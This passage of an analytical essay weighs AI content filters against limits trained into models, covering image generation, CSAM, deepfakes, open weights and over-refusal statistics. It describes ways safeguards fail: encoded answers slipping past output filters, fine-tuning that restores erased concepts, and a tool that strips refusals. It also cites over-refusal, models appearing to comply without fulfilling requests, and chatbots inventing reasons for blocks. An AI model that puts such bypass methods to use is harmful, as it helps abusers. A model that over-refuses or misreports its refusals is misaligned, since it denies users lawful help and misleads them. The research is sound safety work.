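That exception matters a great deal for image models. People can recognise most sexual images of young children immediately, so the output theorem doesn't imply that a detector must miss them. Existing detectors do miss many, but for more ordinary reasons, such as poor training data. Non-consensual imagery is hard to detect because evidence of consent is missing, and more computing power wouldn't supply it.

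The prompt theorem is also about a model deliberately built to follow hidden instructions, and a company has no reason to build its own image generator that way. Ball and colleagues accept that the construction is contrived, but reply that theoretical weaknesses often become practical ones. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network that seemed unrealistic until attackers used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. They conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, but this doesn't rule out every added filter, since a probe like Anthropic's has that access.

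*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that filters can't reliably judge text by its meaning. It starts with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program does something forbidden. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but virus detection is still hard in practice.

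Their second argument covers answers of limited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule that the user specifies, and the output filter doesn't know the rule. For any harmless text, some rule would produce it from a harmful one. Any harmless-looking answer could therefore be a harmful answer in disguise, so a filter can catch every disguised answer only by blocking everything. The argument assumes that the model follows such rules without mistakes and that the filter sees only the answer.

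This argument for limits inside the model is stronger than it may first seem, because the model has access to the rule it applied. But a filter that reads the request and answer together may have access to that rule too, which is one reason to prefer Anthropic's "exchange" classifier to separate checks. The argument is much weaker for image generators. Someone who wants a fake nude normally wants to look at it immediately, so the output filter receives the same recognisable picture as the user.

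Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can assemble something prohibited from answers that are each harmless, which checking each answer separately can't prevent. They recommend treating moderation as a security problem and using access controls and user monitoring, so their paper supports vetting and account bans more than trained refusals.

### Why an imperfect filter can be good enough

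A proof that every filter has a gap doesn't show that no filter is good enough, because it doesn't show how many people will find the gap. Suppose a service has 10,000 abusive users. Its filter is close to useless if 6,000 of them find a gap before the provider closes their accounts, but not if only three do.

Whether three successes are acceptable depends on what the three users get. Three insulting poems are tolerable if the service is useful, but three sexual images of a real child are a serious matter. Requiring zero risk would rule out limited models as well as filtered ones, since neither can guarantee it, and would leave only models that can't draw people at all. It is fairer to compare designs by how much harm each allows and which lawful uses it gives up.

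The proofs give developers a reason not to rely on a fixed list of test prompts. Developers also need testers who change their prompts after each refusal, and they have to keep testing after release.

### Refusals fail too

Trained refusals also fail, which is a problem for supporters of limits inside the model. Most attempts to bypass Claude's safety training succeeded when there were no classifiers around it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of OpenAI's advanced cybersecurity requests even with its filters off. The two results come from different models and subjects, but they are consistent with refusals stopping most people who ask directly and far fewer of those who work at getting around them.

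Limits in the training data fail differently from outside filters, because prompting can't make a model use a skill it never learned. But they are imprecise, and Thorn accepts that excessive cleaning of the data can reduce a model's other abilities. The odd mothers and missing playgrounds are evidence of this.

The two approaches work well together because a limited model forces an abuser to try more often, and the filter can catch each attempt. Suppose an input filter catches 80% of prohibited requests and the provider closes the account at the first catch. If the model always produces what the user requests, the user has a 20% chance of getting a prohibited picture before being caught. If the model succeeds only 23% of the time, as in the glasses experiment with the smaller collection, the chance falls to about 5%. This assumes that attempts are independent and that the user can't return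 with another account.

Even a weak limit inside a hosted model can be worth having. But if the provider doesn't ban users who try to get around it, most of the benefit disappears, because they can keep trying.

### What would settle it for each kind of material

Developers need to know how many of a permissive model's sexual images of invented children a good detector would miss. They also need to know how much separation reduces the number of these images the model generates when it is trained on a commercial-sized dataset. Nobody seems to have published either figure for a permissive model. OpenAI's new classifier missed too many abusive test images for a service to rely on it alone if the model generates whatever people ask for.

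Separation would also limit few services, because few need to generate both images of children and sexual images. An adult image service doesn't need to depict children, and a family photo editor can work without generating nudity. A company that wants to offer both services could train two models. Because detectors are still poor, any developer who wants to put both capabilities in one model should have to justify it.

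Thorn suggests an indirect way to check the result without making illegal images. If a model easily draws both adult sexual content and realistic children, and generally combines concepts well, it can probably produce CSAM. Counting prompts, as in the glasses experiment, can show that a defence is too weak, but a high count wouldn't prove it strong enough, because a determined offender may be willing to wait for days.

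In the glasses experiment, filtering gave no measurable protection to a particular child when the user already had photographs of that child and used them to adapt the model. The important measures for protecting real children are therefore how reliably the service recognises a child in an uploaded photograph and whether it then refuses every sexual edit.

Preventing non-consensual sexual images of adults depends even more on controls outside the training data. A model can make these images if it can draw adult nudity and preserve a person's face, and both abilities have lawful uses. An adult service can't give up the first, but it can refuse to edit photographs of real people. Whether it should depends on how often its filters mistake a real person for an invented one and how many adults would lose edits they had agreed to. If the filters make many such mistakes, the service should stop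 accepting all uploaded photographs of people. It would still have to block requests for celebrities whose faces the model learned in training.

For erotic text, the most useful figure would be how often a model adds prohibited material that nobody asked for. An output filter may be enough if this happens in one of every 10,000 requests for lawful stories. If it happens in one of every 50, users making lawful requests will regularly encounter blocked scenes or prohibited material, and the developer should change the model.

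Anthropic's filters for weapon-making instructions already seem affordable and accurate enough to use widely, at least on models that also refuse such requests. To settle whether filters are enough on their own, someone would have to put the same filters on a model that never refuses and let skilled testers attack it. If the testers still found almost no way past the filters, there would be little reason to strip the model of knowledge that chemistry and biology students also need.

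## Can any control survive once the weights are public?

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out the filters, and no provider can log their requests or close their account. The remaining controls are the limits the developer trained into the weights, which users can gradually remove with further training, and pressure on the places where people find models. The most durable limit so far came from removing specialised biology from a text model's training data. Nobody seems to have shown a comparable result for nudity, which users can teach a model with pictures that are easy to find.

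### The filter that came with Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model released in 2022, came with a filter called the safety checker. Once the model had drawn a picture, a second program, CLIP, turned the picture into an embedding. CLIP can do the same with words, so the checker could measure how close the picture was to each concept on a list, such as "nude". If sᵢ is the picture's similarity to concept i and tᵢ is the threshold for that concept, the checker blocked the picture whenever

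sᵢ > tᵢ for at least one i,

and the user got a black image instead. *UnsafeBench* (2024) counts 20 concepts on the list and *DiffGuard* (2024) counts 17. The developers published the concepts' embeddings but not the words behind them. Their description of the model, reproduced in DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4*, explains that they hid the words to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Researchers worked them out anyway.

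The checker also blocked harmless pictures. Boykis (2022) describes asking for dolphins and getting a black image. Testing each picture against a long list makes such errors more likely. If each of 17 comparisons wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless pictures, and their errors were independent, the checker would black out about 8% of them.

The developers described the model's "intended use" as being with the checker, but the weights worked just as well without it. Even *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a paper on making Stable Diffusion's pictures safer, didn't use the checker because it raised too many false alarms, though the paper described it as suitable for warning users. A default filter like this can keep people from seeing a nude picture by accident, but it doesn't stop someone who wants one.

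### Filtering the training data

If the filter is optional, the developer can try to make the model itself unable to produce the material. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* offers a way to judge whether this works. The time an abuser needs is

t₁ + t₂ × Q,

where t₁ is the time it takes to alter the model, t₂ is the time it takes to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of pictures needed for a likely success. The developer of a hosted model can concentrate on raising Q. With open weights, a high Q is worth little if a user can bring it back down by altering the model, so t₁ has to be high too, ideally close to the effort of training a new model. At present, altering an image model takes less than an hour.

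In the experiment with children wearing glasses, a short round of further training almost cancelled the effect of filtering. The user needed one more prompt than with an unfiltered model when the smaller collection was used, and no extra prompts with the larger one. Perfect filtering doesn't solve this either, because further training was enough to add the new cartoon character, which the researchers' older model had never seen. They conclude that filtering out children gives "no protection to open-weight models".

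Filtering out explicit pictures had not fully worked for Stable Diffusion 2 either, but filtering has worked much better for text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter searched for terms from a list and kept the more than 90% of documents that contained too few of them to need a closer look. In one version, the researchers removed all the other documents. In another, a classifier picked out some of the harmless ones to keep for the final phase of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

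The researchers tested the filtered models with questions on related but harmless biology. The models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test, and the researchers found no loss on unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) from relevant scientific papers. The filtered models remained resistant to this training, whereas several hundred steps or fewer are consistently enough to undo earlier safeguards.

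O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone equipped to run 100 can cheaply run thousands more. They think the right text would be harder to get than the computing power. The papers in their test came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The result is unlikely to carry over to nudity, because teaching an image model what naked adults look like doesn't require experts or a budget.

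Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for habits such as toxic language. When other researchers filtered toxic language out of training data, their models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works only on precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents. Abusive sexual stories need no rare facts, so filtering probably won't work on them either. Even when filtering removes facts, the model can still use them if a user pastes them into the prompt or the model finds them with a search tool.

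### Erasing a concept after training

Training a large image model again from scratch is expensive, so many researchers try to remove a concept from a finished one. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise it should take out of the picture. Call its prediction without a prompt N and its prediction for the prompt "gun" G. The difference, G − N, is the push towards guns. One family of methods retrains the model so that its prediction for "gun" becomes

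N − λ(G − N),

where λ is a positive number. Asking for a gun then pushes the picture away from guns.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested how long erasure lasts. They erased guns from Stable Diffusion with several methods, then fine-tuned each model on four pictures of a dog, as an owner might to get portraits of a pet. The fine-tuning was not meant to restore the guns. The table shows how often guns appeared, first with standard prompts and then with prompts written by a program to recover the concept.

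| Method | Standard prompts, before | Standard prompts, after | Adversarial prompts, before | Adversarial prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE without its protective step | 0% | 34% | 4% | 44% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

Attention heads are small components of the model that help relate the words of the prompt to parts of the picture. The researchers noticed that some of these heads hardly change when someone fine-tunes an ordinary model. If erasure has altered these stable heads, later fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards their original behaviour. The researchers' own method, SHACE, therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads alone and makes its changes elsewhere.

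Almost all the percentages in these tests are even numbers, so each test probably used about 50 prompts. The difference between 6% for SHACE and 8% for ResAlign would then be a single picture. On adversarial prompts, the gap between 16% and 56% is too large to be chance. The fourth row shows the risk of testing a model only before release. Without the protective step, SHACE started with the best scores in the table but had the worst score on standard prompts after the dog pictures.

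Li and colleagues say that neither SHACE nor any similar method offers a general guarantee against someone who deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept. Erasure can keep honest users from restoring an ability by accident, but it may not stop an abuser who has suitable pictures for retraining.

### Training a model to resist alteration

Some developers try to protect a finished text model against later changes. In one technique, circuit breaking, they train the model on harmful and harmless examples together. The training keeps the model's activations the same for harmless examples but turns them in an unrelated direction for harmful ones, so that the model can no longer use the relevant information it learned.

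O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with data filtering. Before anyone altered the models, the two worked about equally well. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, with no biology in it, then made circuit breaking ineffective very quickly but had no such effect on the filtered models. A likely explanation is that training a finished model usually changes it only superficially and leaves the unwanted abilities intact, whereas a filtered model never acquired them.

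Circuit breaking is still a useful addition to filtering because it made models worse at using dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, which filtering can't do. But when the researchers combined further training with facts in the prompt, every defence they tested failed.

It is hard to say which technique is best overall. *TamperBench* (2026) argues that the results of tamper-resistance studies can't be compared because the studies use different attacks, assumptions and measures. It offers a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight text models, some with special defences, under nine kinds of tampering. Until developers report results on a shared test, a claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" means little unless it states how much retraining the model withstood and on what data.

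### Add-ons that imitate real people

People can adapt an image model by downloading a small add-on, for instance one that reproduces a particular person's face, so they rarely need to retrain the whole model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", nearly all meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. Making one could take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

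The researchers also manually examined 15,349 of the more popular models on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 imitated real people, and 96% of those people were women. Not all of them were famous; one model tagged "Celebrity" imitated an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

Neither number measures how many fake nudes people made, because one downloaded model can produce thousands of pictures or none. About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude", but Civitai forbade sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to disclose that purpose. The 15 million downloads are better evidence of how far the tools had spread by the time Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025.

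### Why uncensored text models are hard to remove

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored text models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A typical model has far fewer downloads than the average because a few models are very popular. The tenth most downloaded model had 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least 14% of the total. Hugging Face had labeled only 16.5% of these models as not suitable for all audiences, and the label does not remove a model from the site.

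The count by 10a Labs described earlier is newer and gives a similar total, but it covers only uploads since January 2024 and uses a different definition. Comparing the two counts therefore can't show whether the total has grown, but the monthly rate can. In late 2025 someone released a tool that removes refusals with a single command. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original models a month before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

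Compressed copies make these models hard to withdraw. One producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies, mostly under other people's accounts. If Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies stay up, some of them on other sites. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, though, and one of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Banning a few busy accounts could make a model harder to find for a while, but other people can make new copies.

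### Licences, hosting sites and the law

A licence or a statement of permitted uses is the weakest of the remaining controls. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4* describes the model as intended for research only and lists misuses, such as deliberately creating hostile images. Such terms may influence a company that a developer could sue, but an anonymous user at home can ignore them.

Hosting sites can do more, and their rules seem to matter. Hugging Face forbade content showing people without their consent, while Civitai, before its ban, allowed models of real people as long as the example pictures weren't suggestive. Among the newer image models that Hawkins and colleagues examined, which were based on a model called Flux, 14.5% of those on Hugging Face imitated real people, compared with 35% on Civitai. The rules may explain only part of the gap, because the two sites attract different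 users. Hugging Face also still hosted 186 of these models imitating real people, which suggests it enforced its rule loosely.

Civitai enforced its ban on realistic models of children much better. Hawkins and colleagues found none there, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. But uploaders still have the files that the site blocks. In December 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with legal permission to search for CSAM, found 202 models on a single dark-web forum, including some that imitated known victims of abuse.

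Search engines can hide a download page, and payment firms can pressure a site that needs their services, as they did with Civitai. Neither can control a file that one person sends privately to another.

The law can, at least in principle, apply to a file on a private computer. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image generator", with up to five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June 2026 as the date the Act takes effect. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that the Act also covers generators of fake intimate images of real people, and that an image generator can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which seems to include weights and add-ons.

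The CSAM offence applies to things made or adapted to create CSAM, so it probably doesn't cover a general image model that someone could misuse. This limit seems reasonable because it avoids criminalising everyone who has a copy of Stable Diffusion. The files are hard to find because police normally have to search a suspect's device, though the Act lets border officers require someone to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that person of carrying digital CSAM.

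Other countries have gone less far. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) notes that in March the United States had no federal law explicitly banning such generators, and that the EU was still negotiating one. A US district court had also ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated CSAM, though not its production.

### Does moderating hosted services only move offenders elsewhere?

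Offenders can avoid a hosted service's strict filters by running an open model at home, so the filters may look pointless. The IWF's evidence partly supports this argument. It calls open-source systems the "tool of choice for offenders" who make CSAM with AI. Its analysts have seen members of some dark-web forums advise one another against cloud services such as Grok, and some forums ban people who try to use them.

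But the members' reason weakens the argument. They worry that a company will keep their data and that someone will trace them, so logs and reporting already keep some committed offenders away from hosted services. If providers stopped checking, these people would gain access to tools that are easier to use than open models and, by the estimates the IWF cites, several months ahead of them.

The IWF's totals are also consistent with open models being an important source. Its analysts identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cites the spread of open-source video models in 2025, but cautions that the total also depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a combined total of 8,029 images and videos, up 14%. If both years'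 figures count the same things, still images must have fallen by about a third while videos rose. Offenders seem to have moved to video, or analysts to have focused more on it, soon after open tools made it practical.

Most people who make fake nudes don't belong to dark-web forums. In South Korea's 2024 deepfake crisis, which affected more than 200 schools, universities and military units, over 80% of the people arrested were teenagers, the IWF reports. In a British survey it cites, 12% of people aged 13 to 17 had seen others their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of someone. Many such users would give up if they had to install a model and learn how to run it. Open image models had been available for more than three years when Grok was used to make sexualised images in large numbers, which suggests that easier tools lead to much more misuse.

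Suppose a hosted service's filters stop 10,000 people who would each have made one fake nude if it took one click. If 500 of them set up an open model and make one picture each, the filters have prevented 95% of the pictures. If 9,000 do, the filters have prevented 10%. Nobody seems to have measured what share of blocked users switch to an open model. The share is probably low among bored 15-year-olds and high among people who have collected abuse images for years, so a filter can be very worthwhile without having much effect on the most dangerous users.

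The share could rise as open tools get easier to use. 10a Labs counted 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use uncensored text models, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 each month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before the new tool increased the supply of models, and coincided with the growth of Ollama, a program that lets people install and run a model with one command. Convenience seems to have mattered more than the number of models available. The IWF reports that image tools have also become more convenient, with single applications now doing what used to take several.

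Many users who leave a strict hosted service won't install anything, because they can use a nudifying website that runs a model for them. This is still displacement, but these users have moved to a company with a web address, suppliers and usually a way to take payment. Regulators have a much better chance of stopping that company than of finding a model file on someone's home computer.

### The case for open weights

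Open weights also have large benefits for research and moderation. Outsiders can test concept erasure or resistance to tampering only on models they can alter. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could study the effects of the filtering. A small site can run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard on its own machines to check users' messages without sending them to another company.

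Running a model at home also keeps conversations private. This matters to people writing about their own abuse, for example, because a hosted filter might flag their requests.

Open weights also support competition. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so without open weights, most companies and universities would depend on a handful of providers and have to accept their prices and rules. A provider can also withdraw a model overnight, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. People with their own copy of a model can keep using it whatever the developer or a government decides, which protects abusers as well as novelists from a sudden change of policy.

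Most uses of uncensored models aren't clearly harmful. 10a Labs classed the other 75% of applications as ambiguous, meaning they could serve good or bad purposes. A developer might also argue that one more open model makes little difference when thousands are already available. That argument is fairly convincing for a text model that writes erotica about as well as its predecessors.

This argument is less convincing for a better image model. When Flux came out in August 2024, uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped, and by December 44% of the new Flux add-ons that Hawkins and colleagues examined there imitated real people. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the jump, but it suggests that people who make these imitations take up a better model quickly, even when they already have others. A developer therefore needs a stronger reason to publish the weights of an image model that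 clearly improves on existing open ones and can both draw nudity and preserve a face. Because published weights can't be recalled, a developer that is unsure can host the model first, see what people try to do with it, and release the weights later.

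## What does strict moderation cost legitimate users?

People who run an open model at home can avoid a provider's moderation mistakes, but most people use hosted services and see only what the filters allow. In a March 2025 test of hard cases, OpenAI added its chat model's refusals to the filters around its image generator. Unsafe results fell by about a third, while wrongful refusals more than doubled. The increase in wrongful refusals was far smaller on requests like those of ordinary users. But moderation errors affect some people much more than others, because moderation tools wrongly flag text about certain groups two to five times as often as text in general.

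### Who gets blocked by mistake

Filters make most of their mistakes on borderline content, which some people need for their ordinary work. A sex educator needs the same anatomical words as a pornographer, and someone writing about their own childhood abuse has to describe what a filter is designed to detect. Adult artists, crime novelists, nurses and researchers who study hate speech have similar problems.

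*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports several such refusals. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5 classed four harmless creative prompts as dangerous cyber content and did so again when the researchers retried them.

A wrongful refusal can do more harm when the question is about health. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that participants sometimes preferred chatbots to health professionals for questions about sexual and reproductive health, and often made decisions based only on the chatbot's answers. The survey of LGBTQ+ people in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) includes questions about using a chatbot for help with gender-affirming care, setting boundaries with a partner and preparing for a new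 sexual experience. A crude filter for sexual content could easily misclassify questions on these topics as requests for erotica.

### The case for adult freedom, and the reply

People who want looser rules often cite fiction, which depends on events that nobody would approve of in life. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected such arguments from Reddit in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*. One ChatGPT user pointed out that a medieval story "will probably contain fighting and violence" and can still be good. Others complained that AI services refuse content that is acceptable on network television or in books for young teenagers. They wanted services to consider how a user intends to use a text or picture, instead of applying one rule to everybody.

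OpenAI's leaders have some sympathy with this view. Sam Altman called the March 2025 image launch "a new high-water mark for us in allowing creative freedom", according to *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*.

One commenter in the Reddit discussions disagreed, writing of ChatGPT's refusal to make pornography that they were "really glad this sort of thing wasn't available in my teens". The comparison with television fails for a girl whose classmates make a fake nude of her, because an actor agreed to the scene and she didn't. A novelist who is wrongly refused can usually reword the request or use another tool, but the girl can't take back a picture that other people have saved.

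Supporters and opponents of strict moderation are mostly talking about different material. The argument for freedom is strong for erotic stories about invented adults, since banning them protects hardly any identifiable person, but very weak for sexual edits of a stranger's photograph. A filter strict enough to block nearly every fake nude of a real person will also block some pictures of invented people, so protecting others partly restricts artists who make adult images.

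### How much safety a refusal buys

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports how often the image generation system avoided unsafe images and how often it complied with permitted requests. Outside testers tried to get forbidden images from the generator, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. OpenAI ran the test with only the prompt and output filters, then again with the chat model also able to refuse. It repeated the comparison on machine-written prompts and on prompts meant to resemble real use.

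| Test | Unsafe results, filters only | Unsafe results, filters and refusals | Permitted requests refused, filters only | Permitted requests refused, filters and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' prompts | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Machine-written prompts | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Prompts resembling real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Testers' prompts on erotic content | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
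| Machine-written prompts on erotic content | 1.0% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% |

On the testers' prompts, the share of safe results rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, while the share of permitted requests handled correctly fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. If a service received equal numbers of prohibited and permitted requests like these, the chat model's refusals would block about five permitted requests for every unsafe image they prevented. On the machine-written prompts, they would block more than eleven for every unsafe image prevented.

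With prompts resembling real use, both rates changed by only 0.3 points, which is about one wrongful refusal per unsafe image prevented if permitted and prohibited requests are equally common. But real users make far more permitted requests. With 100 permitted requests for each prohibited one, there would be roughly 100 wrongful refusals per unsafe image prevented, or between 50 and 200 allowing for rounding. That many refusals would be justified to prevent an image that sexualised a child, but not to prevent a slightly too gory image of a zombie.

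The refusals helped least with erotic content. On the testers' prompts, the drop from 2.9% to 2.1% was about three images at most, because the set had only 364 examples. The filters alone already refused roughly one permitted request in ten.

These results support using outside filters instead of trained refusals where an occasional failure is tolerable. Without the refusals, the system handled many more permitted requests correctly and let through only slightly more unsafe images. However, the generator was not uncensored, and a more permissive one might have produced more unsafe images for the filters to catch.

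To protect children, OpenAI accepted that it would block more legitimate edits. At launch, it didn't let users edit photographs of real-looking children, and it tuned the classifier that enforced this rule to label doubtful cases as "child". The classifier caught 97% of the realistic children in a test set, but about one in five of the images it labelled as realistic children showed something else. A young-looking adult might therefore be unable to edit a photograph of herself.

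### Newer figures

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (September 2025) also reports wrongful blocks. Its test is especially relevant to uncensored models because OpenAI generated the videos with a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which lacks the usual refusals, and then ran its filters on them.

| Subject | Unsafe videos caught | Permitted videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
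| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The filters caught the largest share of unsafe videos in the self-harm category, but they also wrongly blocked permitted videos most often there. For sexual content, however, they caught a larger share of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked permitted ones less often when the video used a real person's likeness. The rule for those videos is probably easier to apply because it forbids almost anything sexual. All the prompts came from adversarial testing, so wrongful blocks should be rarer in everyday use.

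OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't cover over-blocking, but outsiders can compare services by giving them the same harmless prompts. To study stereotypes, *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requested 5,493 images of scenes such as a person sprinting on a track. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. Most of the missing images were for prompts about race, religion and profession. Technical faults may explain some of them, but such a large gap suggests much of the over-blocking is avoidable.

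A system can also get stricter without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attaching a blank image to text requests made models refuse more of both. Gemma-3-12B's refusals rose from 76.9% to 92.5% for harmful requests and from 4.5% to 15.6% for harmless ones. Refusals by Qwen3-VL-2B, a smaller model, rose from 90% to 97% for harmful requests but from 40% to 74% for harmless ones. A company that tested only harmful requests would count both changes as improvements.

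### Whose writing gets flagged

The racial gap in OpenAI's CSAM classifier was in the abuse it missed, but moderation can also be unequal in what it wrongly blocks. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) tested five moderation systems on text that should have been allowed. The five were Llama Guard, a moderation model based on Meta's Llama, and systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Jigsaw (a Google unit that makes tools for moderating comments).

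The researchers combined about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, with about 24,000 items meant to resemble what people write with AI. Most of the latter were film and television plots, and the researchers treated plots rated suitable for 13-year-olds as acceptable. They tagged the texts by whether they concerned any of nine groups, defined by gender, race, religion, sexual orientation or disability. For each group, they calculated

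share of the group's acceptable texts that a system flagged ÷ share of all acceptable texts that it flagged.

A result of 2 means that the system wrongly flags text about that group twice as often as text in general. For the three systems that return a simple yes or no, the worst results on the AI-related texts were:

| System | Acceptable text flagged overall | Worst-affected group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
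| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3% | Men | 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | 6% | Non-Christian religions | 2.35 |
| Anthropic's Claude, with a moderation prompt | 8% | Men | 2.96 |

Claude wrongly flagged about a quarter of the acceptable texts about men. Films about men may contain more fighting, so this doesn't show that Claude was biased against men. The most consistent effect was on text about non-Christian religions, which every system was more likely to flag or score as harmful, even after the researchers allowed for text length and other differences.

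The reasons for the flags often followed stereotypes. Systems tended to associate disability with self-harm and non-Christian religions with hate, and to treat text about both gay and straight people as sexual. The researchers also tested short phrases that differed only in the identity term, so that plot could not affect the results. OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged the phrases about LGBT people at 3.6 times its overall rate and those about straight people at 1.8 times, but hardly any about the other groups. A gay teenager's diary could be wrongly flagged even if it described nothing sexual.

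Jigsaw's system treated the groups much more equally, with a worst ratio of 1.58. Jigsaw had worked on the problem for years, which suggests that other companies could reduce it too. The companies may have improved their tools since these tests, but they would need to publish similar measurements to show it.

### Different languages, different answers

In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues looked for unequal treatment across languages and countries. They wrote 1,118 sensitive questions and statements, translated them into 13 languages and collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 text models. For the online models, they sent the requests through connections in up to 12 countries. They counted outright refusals as "hard" moderation and replies that were evasive, incomplete or full of warnings as "soft" moderation.

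Models moderated 33.8% of Zulu prompts, 27.6% of German ones and 22.4% of Portuguese ones. German had the most outright refusals, at 13.3%, while Zulu had the most soft moderation, at 24.9%. Models probably learn from much less Zulu text, which may make them more cautious. Translation may also have contributed, because the researchers used Google Translate for Zulu and DeepL for German and Portuguese.

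Moderation rates also varied with the location of the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated the same set of statements about German politics more than 50% of the time when the request came from India, about 35% from Germany and 29% from Brazil. Rates differed even more between models. On sexuality-related prompts about Germany, Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54.4% and GPT-4.1 only 6.9%.

None of these rates measures over-blocking, because Lipphardt and colleagues chose prompts likely to trigger moderation, and moderating some of them was appropriate. Their classifier also counted a reply as moderated when the model disagreed with a hateful statement about gay people. The differences are still a concern, since asking a question in Zulu shouldn't make it more dangerous.

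Soft moderation is also harder for users to notice. The median moderated reply had 398 characters, compared with 906 for the others, and someone who gets a short, vague answer may assume there is nothing more to know. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes newer models such as GPT-5 appearing to comply with requests without fulfilling them. For example, a model may offer to paraphrase a passage without its demeaning language, which doesn't help a historian who needs the exact words.

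### What moderation is like for users

Gao and colleagues analysed 130 Reddit posts and their 3,839 comments about creative work on six AI services. Users reported that all six blocked plainly malicious requests, but they also complained that five blocked harmless ones and that moderators on all six ignored the creative context. One user who wanted a portrait from an image generator believed it had banned the word "headshot" because of its violent meaning.

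Explanations for blocks were often unhelpful. Some services told users only that they had broken a rule. When users asked the chatbot why, it sometimes made up a reason, because a separate filter had made the decision and the chatbot had no information about it. One user described using up much of a limited message allowance to find out which word had caused a block.

Others became cautious. A former user of ChatGPT's image generator described having an idea but not trying it for fear of triggering a warning. Counts of refused requests don't include requests that users decide not to make.

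The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "censor" and "ban", and people rarely post about a filter that works well, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common the problems are. They are better evidence of how mistakes affect people and how hard it can be to get them corrected.

### The privacy cost of watching users

A provider that links requests over time or investigates repeated abuse has to keep records of what people write, and sometimes have staff read them. Five of the 14 services that Gao and colleagues studied mention human review in their policies. OpenAI uses both automated systems and human reviewers to look for biological misuse of Images 2.5. A user may accept human review of requests about weapons but object strongly to a stranger reading a sexual fantasy or a question about a miscarriage.

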